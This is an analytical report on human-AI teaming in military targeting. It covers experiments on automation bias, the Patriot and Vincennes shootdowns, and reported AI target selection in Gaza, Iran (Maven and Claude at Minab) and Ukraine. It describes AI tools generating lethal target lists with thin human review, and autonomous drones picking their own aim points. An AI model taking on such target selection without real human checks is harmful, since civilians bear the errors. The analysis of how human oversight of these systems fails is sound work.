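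A Cold War false alarm, which Scharre also discusses, shows how this can work. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no better view of the launch sites than the satellites did. But he thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov was right because he used knowledge about people that the system lacked, though we can't tell from one famous success how often officers in his position would be right.

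### Knowing whom to believe

When a human and a machine make different errors, the team benefits only if somebody can tell which one is wrong. Under the agreement rule, a disagreement means no attack, but in most teams a person hears the machine's advice and then chooses. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which several tasks had the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI, yet two of them had very different results.

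| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The human-AI team did better on the birds than either the human or the AI alone. On the hotel reviews, people did better with the AI than without it, but they would have done better still by accepting all of its answers.

If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, both were right about 40 reviews in every 100, and exactly one of them was right about another 48. The AI was right on 33 of those and the person on 15. Assuming that people kept the answers on which both were right, a team score of 69 means the team chose correctly on only 29 of the 48, fewer than the 33 it would have got right by following the AI.

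In the bird task, exactly one partner was right in about 36 of every 100 cases. The person was right in 22 of those 36, and the team picked the right answer in about 31. So the participants could tell fairly well when the AI had spotted something they had missed and when to ignore it.

A team therefore beats both members only if the person settles disagreements better than someone who always sides with the stronger member. In the review task, participants had to settle more than 69 per cent of disagreements correctly, and they managed about 60. In the bird task, they needed more than 61 per cent and managed about 86. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, which fits these results but is still a hypothesis.

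Wood proposes that soldiers work with autonomous systems the way handlers work with dogs. A handler doesn't need to know how a dog's nose works, but learns from long practice when to rely on it. The analogy is attractive, but software can change much faster than a dog's sense of smell. If engineers retrain the software whenever the enemy repaints its trucks, the handler's experience may be out of date.

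### What the experiments found

The bird and hotel-review experiments are among 106 that Vaccaro and colleagues found in a search of work published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the full set yielded 370 separate results. Vaccaro and colleagues compared results across different tasks using Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two groups' average performance by the typical spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.5 is a medium-sized difference.

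| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Overall, the teams clearly did better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone. As with the birds and the reviews, teams typically beat both members when the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

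The kind of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, teams did worse than the better partner (−0.27). Choosing whether to attack a truck is a decision task. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making pictures, teams did slightly better than the better partner (+0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

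The right comparison for an army depends on what it would use instead of a human-machine team. If soldiers now choose targets unaided, and law or policy forbids letting software choose, the team only has to do better than the soldiers, and on this evidence it often would. But anyone who recommends a team as a better protector of civilians than an autonomous weapon has to show that it does better than the machine alone. Supporters of teams sometimes cite evidence that teams outperform humans as if it showed that they also outperform machines.

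These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Its October 2026 edition covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. Teams again did better than people alone (+0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (−0.35). The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown.

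Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI by itself. The rest could show that people did better with the AI's help, but not whether the two together did better than the AI alone.

The new analysis revises one part of the old one. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, too few to show much. In the 2026 analysis, teams with some division of labour did better against both standards. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people alone. The result on divided labour gives Scharre's case mild support, since C-RAM divides the work in this way. However, the experiments with divided work may also have differed in other respects, and Vaccaro and colleagues do not claim that the division caused the improvement.

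AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check, so some of the numbers may be wrong. A large error is less likely because the newer result closely matches the older one, which people compiled.

Neither collection contains much direct evidence about war. The participants in the 2024 studies included doctors, students and online workers, and a typical score counts every mistake equally. A soldier has less time and faces an enemy trying to deceive him. In figures Bloomberg reported for Project Maven in 2024, soldiers recognised tanks more often than the software did. If that is still true, they resemble the people who classified birds, and a team might do better than either soldiers or software alone. If the software has since overtaken them, the hotel reviews would be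 the better comparison.

Military research on the question relies partly on simulation. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, modelled an operator and an AI program that jointly assess whether a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city would be proportionate. The attack might also cut hospital data links. In the model, the AI's authority *U* changes over time at the rate

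0.45*T* + 0.35*S* − 0.25*σ*,

where *T* is the operator's trust, *S* is how far the two share an understanding of the situation, and *σ* is uncertainty about the environment. The team gains authority as trust and understanding grow, and loses it when the situation becomes unclear.

For the first 30 simulated minutes, the human and the AI learned from each other, and the expected military gain narrowly justified the expected harm. Then trust collapsed, the AI abruptly lost its authority, and the military gain turned negative while the risk to civilians stayed high. This is a warning that teamwork can break down when conditions are hardest. But no soldier took part, and the modellers had made the military gain depend partly on the AI's authority, so losing that authority was bound to reduce the gain. Maathuis and Cools also mention an urban search and rescue experiment in which training people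 and robots to learn from each other improved people's understanding of the robot, but not necessarily the team's performance.

### A machine that objects

In most of these teams, the machine proposes an action and a person decides whether to take it. The software that Ramos thinks might have helped his platoon in Khowst comes closer to the reverse, with the machine checking the person. It would flag contradictions but, unlike Arkin's governor, would not block the shot, leaving the decision to him.

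In the town, the person alone picks out 16 fighters and 98 civilians as targets. Suppose the machine issues a warning whenever the person picks a target it would not have flagged. If their errors are independent, the warnings cover 93 of the 98 civilians and about 2 of the 16 fighters, so nearly all of them are correct.

The machine's warnings are much less reliable in a place where half of the 1,000 people are fighters. The person selects 400 fighters and 50 civilians as targets, and the machine warns against shooting 40 of the fighters and about 48 of the civilians. Nearly half of its warnings are wrong. A platoon leader who has learned this may reasonably start to ignore them, even though they would still identify almost every civilian he was about to shoot.

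Ramos's case is harder still, because all his sources agreed and there may have been nothing to contradict. The sources may not have been independent, because men who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to see enemies through a scope.

To give a useful warning, the software would have needed information that he lacked or had not connected. Three American platoons had landed on that ridge, so it could, for example, have used a map of where his own side's soldiers were. C-RAM makes a similar check when it marks out a no-fire sector around friendly aircraft. Checking such a map would not require software that could tell a fighter from a civilian. Protecting civilians in the same way would require a record of which buildings they live in or where they cut grass, and that information isn't reported automatically the way a transponder reports an aircraft's position.

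## Do human operators catch the machine's mistakes?

A human check protects civilians only if the person sometimes overrules the machine. In the invented town, the software flags 18 fighters and 49 civilians, and an operator reviews all 67 people. If he approves 95 per cent of each group, he removes about three people, and about 47 of the 49 civilians stay on the list. Fighters still make up 27 per cent of the list, about the same as if he had removed three people at random.

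Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, can make people act on a wrong answer or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject correct output. American forces have shot down a friendly jet after a mistake of the first kind and an airliner after one of the second.

### The Patriot at Karbala, 2003

On 2 April 2003, batteries of the Patriot air-defence system were moving north into central Iraq to protect advancing American troops against threatened chemical attacks. CNA reconstructs what happened near the Karbala Gap:

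1. Two US Navy F/A-18C jets finished a bombing mission over Baghdad and flew south, trying to avoid Iraqi anti-aircraft missiles.
2. An E-3C, an early-warning aircraft, tracked the jets and reported them as friendly.
3. The Patriot system also tracked them but listed them as unknown. It did not link its own tracks to the E-3C's.
4. The Patriot system then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land in the area it was defending.
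5. The operator ordered the firing units into "operate" mode without examining the track data. The operator had not been monitoring the available information before that either, including the jets' identification as friendly.
6. A few seconds later the system fired automatically. It destroyed the jet and killed the pilot.

The machine failed to connect two tracks of the same aircraft and then misclassified a jet as a missile. The operator could have caught both errors by looking at the data. But the operator ordered a change of mode, and the system could fire without anyone confirming that the object was a missile.

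CNA also lists failures that came before the operator's order. Planners had not set up corridors for aircraft returning to base. The E-3C's crew and the batteries were not working towards a shared picture of the sky, and nobody told higher headquarters, which might have known more, about the decision to engage. Patriot training and doctrine did not emphasise comparing the system's tracks with other information, so the army was partly responsible for the operator's inattention. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, add that established practice favoured the automated settings.

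### The *Vincennes*, 1988

The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead.

Teaching crews to trust machines less might have saved the Navy pilot but not the airline passengers, and teaching them to trust machines more has the reverse problem. In both cases, someone could have seen a correct identification before the shot. At Karbala it came from another aircraft's sensors and crew, so an operator taught to trust the machine would still not have known which source to believe. Comparing the sources in time might have helped in both cases.

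### Random advice about drone strikes

Researchers can measure how often people give in to a machine that is wrong by controlling the machine's answers. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online act as the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as showing enemies or civilians.

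Participants gave an answer, rated their confidence, heard a robot's answer, answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot had told them it was fallible, but they did not know that its answers were random.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72 per cent for first answers to 54 per cent when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65 to 41 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

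The robot's appearance hardly mattered. People changed their answer in 65 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that replied in a text box, and in 68 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid one. Their confidence in their first answer mattered more. In the laboratory, people who changed their answer had rated that confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept it. Participants were also less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

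Holbrook and colleagues think people might have been expected to ignore a machine that disagreed with them half the time, which seems a bit harsh. Two partners who are each right 72 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would disagree in about five of the 12 rounds, and the random robot disagreed in six. Hardly anyone could notice that difference, especially as participants never learned who had been right. Someone who is unsure and cannot check has some reason to listen to a partner who seems competent.

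Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military targeting, and their participants were not soldiers. But some real operators have no better way to check the machine's answer. An officer who sees only a label and a confidence score has less to go on than the participants, who had a memory of the symbol.

### West Point cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn gave people advice they could check for themselves. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants practised five times and then played ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each identification. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

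People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

However, some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. These percentages also include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, so they are not comparable with Holbrook's. Few people were at the top of the knowledge scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

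In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They analyzed only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against a guide.

The researchers found that the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all cases and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Counting only cases where the AI was wrong, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of all cases, so the cadets seemed no less averse to algorithms than the public.

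The 45 per cent may be misleading. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with an AI adviser in about 44 per cent of rounds, would have received AI advice about 519 times in total, whether or not the AI disagreed with them, and the published number of cases is 516. The public's total fits the same pattern. So the count probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If it does, many of the people who were counted as rejecting correct advice had kept a correct answer that the AI confirmed, and people gave way in real disagreements at a higher rate than the published figures.

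The cadets' advantage over the public probably survives this problem. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, so they had more correct answers to give up. (With only two possible answers, 52 per cent is close to guessing.)

Kahn and colleagues think military education may have caused the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022, before chatbots became popular, and the cadets all came from one academy and volunteered in return for course credit. The experiment also could not measure how often people miss something because the machine raises no alarm.

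Weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' is partly a moral judgment, unlike recognising an aircraft, which has a right answer. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had worked in a command simulation for three months with an adviser. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then faced five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with 4 million deaths.

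The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths. 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a person. On average, the cadets became more willing to sacrifice civilians. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. About half of the 30 ended at their original answer.

Neither change was necessarily an error, and some cadets might have changed their answers without any advice. We can't tell how many, because every group received some. But the robot's written recommendation seems to have influenced these judgments about as much as a person's did. If software suggests how much civilian harm is acceptable, officers may well adjust their own view of proportionality to match.

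### Why supervision gets worse

More accurate software can make its operator less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The invented example shows why this is dangerous. At the front, where half the people in view are fighters, about 19 in every 20 flags are correct, so an operator reasonably learns that checking rarely changes anything. If the army then moves him and the software to the town, nearly three-quarters of the flags are wrong. The software's error rates haven't changed, so he can't tell from its behaviour that relying on it has become dangerous.

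Operators may also trust a system with a task it does not perform. Wood points out that a system could reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them without checking whether civilians are nearby. An operator who has watched it hit the right vehicle 50 times might assume that it also checks for civilians.

Someone who only approves a machine's answers also gets less practice at finding their own. Direct military evidence on lost skill is scarce, but *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a related effect. In one experiment, people who had classified items with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. They also carried the bias over to ambiguous items. Learning a machine's bias is different from losing a skill, but both make a human check less independent.

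Time limits make this worse. An operator who spent 20 seconds on each of the 67 flagged people, the review time reported for some targets in Gaza, could finish in about 22 minutes. Spending five minutes on each would take more than five and a half hours. But extra time helps only if the operator has something to examine. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, and more than half the time they still gave in to a robot whose advice was random.

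### Judging first, and test cases

Having operators decide before they see the machine's answer does not prevent every mistake. Everyone in the Holbrook and West Point experiments decided first, and some still changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the machine's. Neither experiment had a group that saw the machine's answer first, so we don't know how much worse people would have done that way.

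In the town example, suppose the operator first judges each of the 67 people without the machine's help, with the same error rates as before, and then sees the machine's label. The table shows the results if he sometimes accepts the machine's label when it differs from his own.

| How often he gives way | Fighters approved (of 18) | Civilians approved (of 49) | Approved people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
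| Never | 14 | 5 | 75% |
| 10% of disagreements | 15 | 9 | 61% |
| 60% of disagreements | 17 | 31 | 35% |
| Always | 18 | 49 | 27% |

Holbrook's laboratory participants gave way close to 60 per cent of the time. An army could prevent much of this damage by not letting an operator who has called someone a civilian reverse that judgment without new information. This rule spares about 26 more civilians than giving way 60 per cent of the time, and misses about two more fighters.

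However, an operator who reviews only people the machine has flagged already knows its answer. For his first judgment to be independent, the software would have to mix in people it did not flag. Adding an equal number would double the work, from 67 reviews to 134.

Planting test cases would take less work. The army could add known civilians to the operator's queue and see how often he approves them as targets. One test for every 20 real nominations would add 5 per cent to his work. An operator who gets 67 nominations a day would face about 20 tests in six days, and if he approved 19 of them, his supervisor would have good reason to intervene. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of fictitious weapons into scans. The tests might also keep operators alert when real errors are rare, but none of these experiments tried them. The army would also need a safeguard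 so that nobody attacks a planted civilian whom the operator has approved.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest related measures called cognitive forcing, such as a compulsory pause or showing the AI's advice only when asked. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. A compulsory 30-second pause in each of the 67 reviews would add about half an hour in total. Such a pause may be acceptable for a planned strike, but a Patriot crew facing a real missile would not have time for it.

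### Showing uncertainty and contrary evidence

Operators need only seconds to read a description of how reliable a system is. The West Point cadets changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from advisers described as extensively tested and trained, and after 4.6 per cent of those from advisers described as still in testing. Comparable members of the public treated the two kinds of adviser almost alike. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

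But in this experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, because the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases. The cadets responded sensibly to a claim about testing that they could not verify. A manufacturer that exaggerated its testing might therefore mislead trained officers more than it would mislead the public. The descriptions also concerned the adviser's record rather than its certainty about a particular aircraft. Information about certainty in individual cases made no clear difference in Vaccaro's first collection.

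The wording on the screen may also matter, and changing it would take no time. *Teammates Instead of Tools* found that participants distrusted an agent most when it reported what it "thinks" a target is, rather than that it had "marked" the target. The paper suggests that "thinks" may prompt people to ask why, though it did not test this explanation.

There is a stronger case for showing operators evidence that contradicts the machine, at least in the Patriot shootdown. A display that put the E-3C's "friendly" report next to the Patriot's "missile" label might have made the operator look again, and reading it would have taken seconds. This is harder with a person on a street, because software or another analyst must first find evidence that he may be a civilian.

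The order of the recommendations could also matter. Most of Tossell's cadets who followed the first recommendation changed their decisions again after the opposite one, which suggests that the latest advice strongly influenced them. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values together, but they didn't test whether this leads to better decisions.

### Workload and training

Limiting how many reviews each operator handles would protect the time needed for each one, but the evidence for such a limit is mostly indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice. Those rounds could differ in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so time pressure may explain only part of the increase.

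Such a limit would demand a lot of reviewers' time. In a district of 100,000 civilians, software with a 5 per cent false positive rate would flag 5,000 of them. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 417 hours, or 52 eight-hour shifts. An army would have to find more reviewers, wait longer, or leave most of the flags unreviewed, which is safe for the civilians as long as an unreviewed flag can never lead to an attack.

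An advantage of training is that most of the time it takes is spent before the fighting. The West Point results are encouraging, but they compare cadets with civilians, not trained soldiers with similar soldiers who did not take the course. After Kahn and colleagues accounted for the other differences, the cadets' general knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. More specific practice may be more useful, such as having Patriot crews compare their tracks with an E-3C's until they do it routinely.

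A short general course on AI could even make operators rely on it too much. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate background in AI relied on its advice more than people with almost none. The survey did not follow people as they learned, so it can't show that a little teaching causes overconfidence. An army could test this by giving its operators wrong AI advice before and after the course and comparing how often they accept it.

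## What has happened to civilians where AI has helped choose targets?

Laboratory tests can show how often people accept wrong advice from a machine, but not how many civilians die in a war as a result. Reporters have published the most about AI targeting in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. The division of work between the software and the people using it was different in each war.

### Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy

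The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’* (2024), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, and described three programs:

- Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants.
- Gospel recommended buildings and other structures to attack.
- Where's Daddy tracked people who were already on the list and alerted the army when one of them entered his family's home.

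The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. About two weeks in, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. After that, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence on each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm it was a man, because the army assumed the armed groups had no female fighters. That check could not catch a man Lavender had wrongly marked.

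The reported 10 per cent is the share of people marked by Lavender who were not militants, well below the 73 per cent in the invented town. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were not militants. Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants, so Lavender could have marked fewer than 0.2 per cent of civilians and still put thousands of them on the list.

The army also judged these errors against its own intelligence. One officer told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications. The officers said Lavender also marked police officers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone.

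Reviewing 37,000 people for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. Five minutes each would have taken about 3,080 hours, which 28 analysts could have done in two weeks of daily eight-hour shifts. They would have needed Arabic and access to the underlying intelligence, but an army of Israel's size could presumably have found 28 such people if it had wanted longer reviews.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It told The Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to Outlook India's summary of the military's position, analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them, and operational commanders decide whether to strike. Abraham's officers also describe a person approving each target. The disagreement is about what that person examined. Records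 of how long each approval took would do much to settle it, but none are public.

### The limits commanders set in Gaza

Lavender's errors explain only part of the reported harm. The officers Abraham interviewed said that in the first weeks the army let them kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant, and several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander. Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues (2024) of The New York Times reported from their own interviews that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike, whereas the limit in earlier wars had seldom been above five. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day, but said it had followed the law. It has rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

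Suppose the army attacks 100 people from Lavender's list in their homes, 10 of whom were marked by mistake, and each strike kills 15 bystanders, the lower of the two reported limits. The strikes kill 1,510 civilians, made up of 1,500 bystanders and the 10 people wrongly marked. A perfect list would have prevented 10 of the strikes and 160 of the deaths. Keeping the flawed list but allowing only one bystander death per strike would have prevented 1,400 deaths.

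Real strikes would often have killed fewer people than the limit allowed. If each strike killed two bystanders, 210 civilians would die in total, and a perfect list would prevent 30 of those deaths. On either assumption, most of the civilians die in attacks on people the software marked correctly.

Where's Daddy probably increased the danger to bystanders. A militant is easier to find at home, but his family is there too. The software made it practical to wait for him to go home, and commanders chose to attack him there. The officers also said that the army preferred unguided bombs for junior militants, to save expensive bombs for more important targets.

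Still, it is hard to separate the harm caused by the software from the harm caused by commanders' decisions. A permissive limit on civilian deaths leads to more deaths when a program supplies 37,000 names as possible targets. Officers also relied on an automated estimate of how many people were in a house. Abraham explains that if the army thought half a neighbourhood had fled, the program counted five people in a house of ten. If all ten were still there, an officer could comply with a limit of five and kill ten. Some targeted men left home between the alert and the bombing, so the strike killed only their families.

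Total deaths in Gaza do not show what AI contributed, because they combine attacks that used Lavender with attacks that used Gospel, artillery, or no such software. In August 2025, The Guardian and +972 reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. Together, these figures imply that about 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. The military disputed the figures, and the true share would be lower if the army had killed many fighters whose names it did not know.

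### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults killed.

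The missiles seem to have hit their intended target. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. According to The New York Times (2026), a fence separated the building from the base by 2016, and satellite images show that the watchtowers near it were gone. The school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop American targets, still labelled the building as military when it sent the data to Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war.

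The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a program that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. As with the hospital at Kunduz, someone on the American side had the right information, but it did not reach the people planning the strike.

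Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that many small failures led to the attack. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to finalise each one. The government had also cut the staff who work on protecting civilians, and those staff never reviewed the site. Target vetting, a further check on the underlying intelligence, is optional, and The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone started it.

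The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development software had built-in alerts for staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency". If the sources are right, people overrode a program that did roughly what CNA hopes AI could do.

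The Pentagon has not released the investigation. Its findings reached Central Command in April, and an official told Egypt Independent that the delay since then came from failures going back years. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and a Pentagon spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the incident remains under investigation. So the account of the causes still rests mainly on anonymous officials, although the satellite images support an important part of it.

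Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using such old data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike the same day killed 22 people. The mission's report is not legally binding.

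### What AI did before the Minab strike

The United States has confirmed that it used AI in the war. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information while people decided what to attack and when. The main system was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing five people familiar with the matter, reports that Israel was also using Maven in the war.

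Press reports describe a larger role for AI than Cooper did. The New Indian Express cites a Washington Post report that Maven was generating and prioritising targets. The Decoder reports that Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But public reporting does not show whether the school was one of them. Maven may have proposed the school, moved it up the list, or only displayed an entry that people had already accepted.

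The false label predated the use of AI, so planners without AI could have made the same mistake. But AI may have sped up the preparation of targets. If people had prepared the first day's targets by hand, they would probably have prepared fewer, and the school might not have been among them. It is also possible that a commander under the same political pressure would have skipped the same checks without AI. Outsiders can't tell from what has been published so far which of these would have happened.

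There is better evidence of overtrust. The investigators found that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, and on Maven in particular, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told reporters that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir does not consider its responsibility. That is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that staff bypassed alerts about old or inconsistent intelligence, unless the alerts came from a different program.

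The United States has responded to the strike partly by using more AI. Hindustan Times reports that Palantir built tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) says that Central Command has tightened its procedures and is using more AI to verify intelligence. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps.

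This is a sensible use of the technology. A program that compared the "military" label with a recent satellite image could have used the painted sports field as evidence that the label might be wrong, and an analyst could have dismissed a false alarm in a few minutes. But nobody has published results from the new tools, and they will protect civilians only if officers in a hurry cannot bypass them as they reportedly bypassed the old alerts.

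### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for The New York Times that a drone was heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, its apparent target, when it hit a wall and exploded on 6 July 2026. The shrapnel killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

Ukrainian investigators had several reasons to think that the drone, a small Russian model called the Molniya, was choosing its own aim point:

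- Drones of this type had cameras but no antennas, so nobody could have steered them by radio.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted a signal.
- Each of the drones they recovered carried a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer made by the American company Nvidia that can run image-recognition software.
- The computer was not encrypted. It held pictures of the terrain for navigation, and the investigators say its code showed which objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

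The last point matters most, because a drone that simply flies to stored coordinates also needs no antenna. It is also the hardest to check from outside. Nvidia confirmed the model of computer from photographs, but that doesn't show what the software did. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's investigation, notes that the photographs show wreckage from two other drones and that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the fatal one. The investigators' conclusion is plausible, but it comes from one side in the war.

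If they are right, a weapon that selected its own aim point killed civilians. But we can learn little from this about whether machines mistake civilians for fighters, since the software was apparently looking for propane tanks and the drone hit a wall. People had sent it to a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed these test drones at petrol station pumps and tanks, and at military recruitment centres. With better guidance, the drone might have blown up the tanks and killed more people. As with the human-piloted drones along the Dnipro, the main danger came from the attackers' choice of target.

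Kateryna Bondar, an expert at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, contains an earlier claim that V2U drones attacked crowds at a market without any link to an operator. But the entry's explanation was generated by AI from press reports, and it includes no evidence comparable to the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia. There may well have been earlier deaths that nobody could document.

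### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their own targets. Digital Trends reports that Ukraine used them against fuel storage sites and military equipment in occupied Crimea. It also reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been removed as defence minister, said the tests had killed no civilians. He might be right, since fuel depots and military vehicles are easier to recognise than people and often stand apart from houses. But Ukraine has a clear interest in saying so. Fedorov also didn't say how many attacks there were, so his claim can't give us a rate of civilian deaths per attack.

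Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 to attack without human direction. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that the drones had no video link and that his company has not repeated the trial. He said the drones would kill everything they found in the area.

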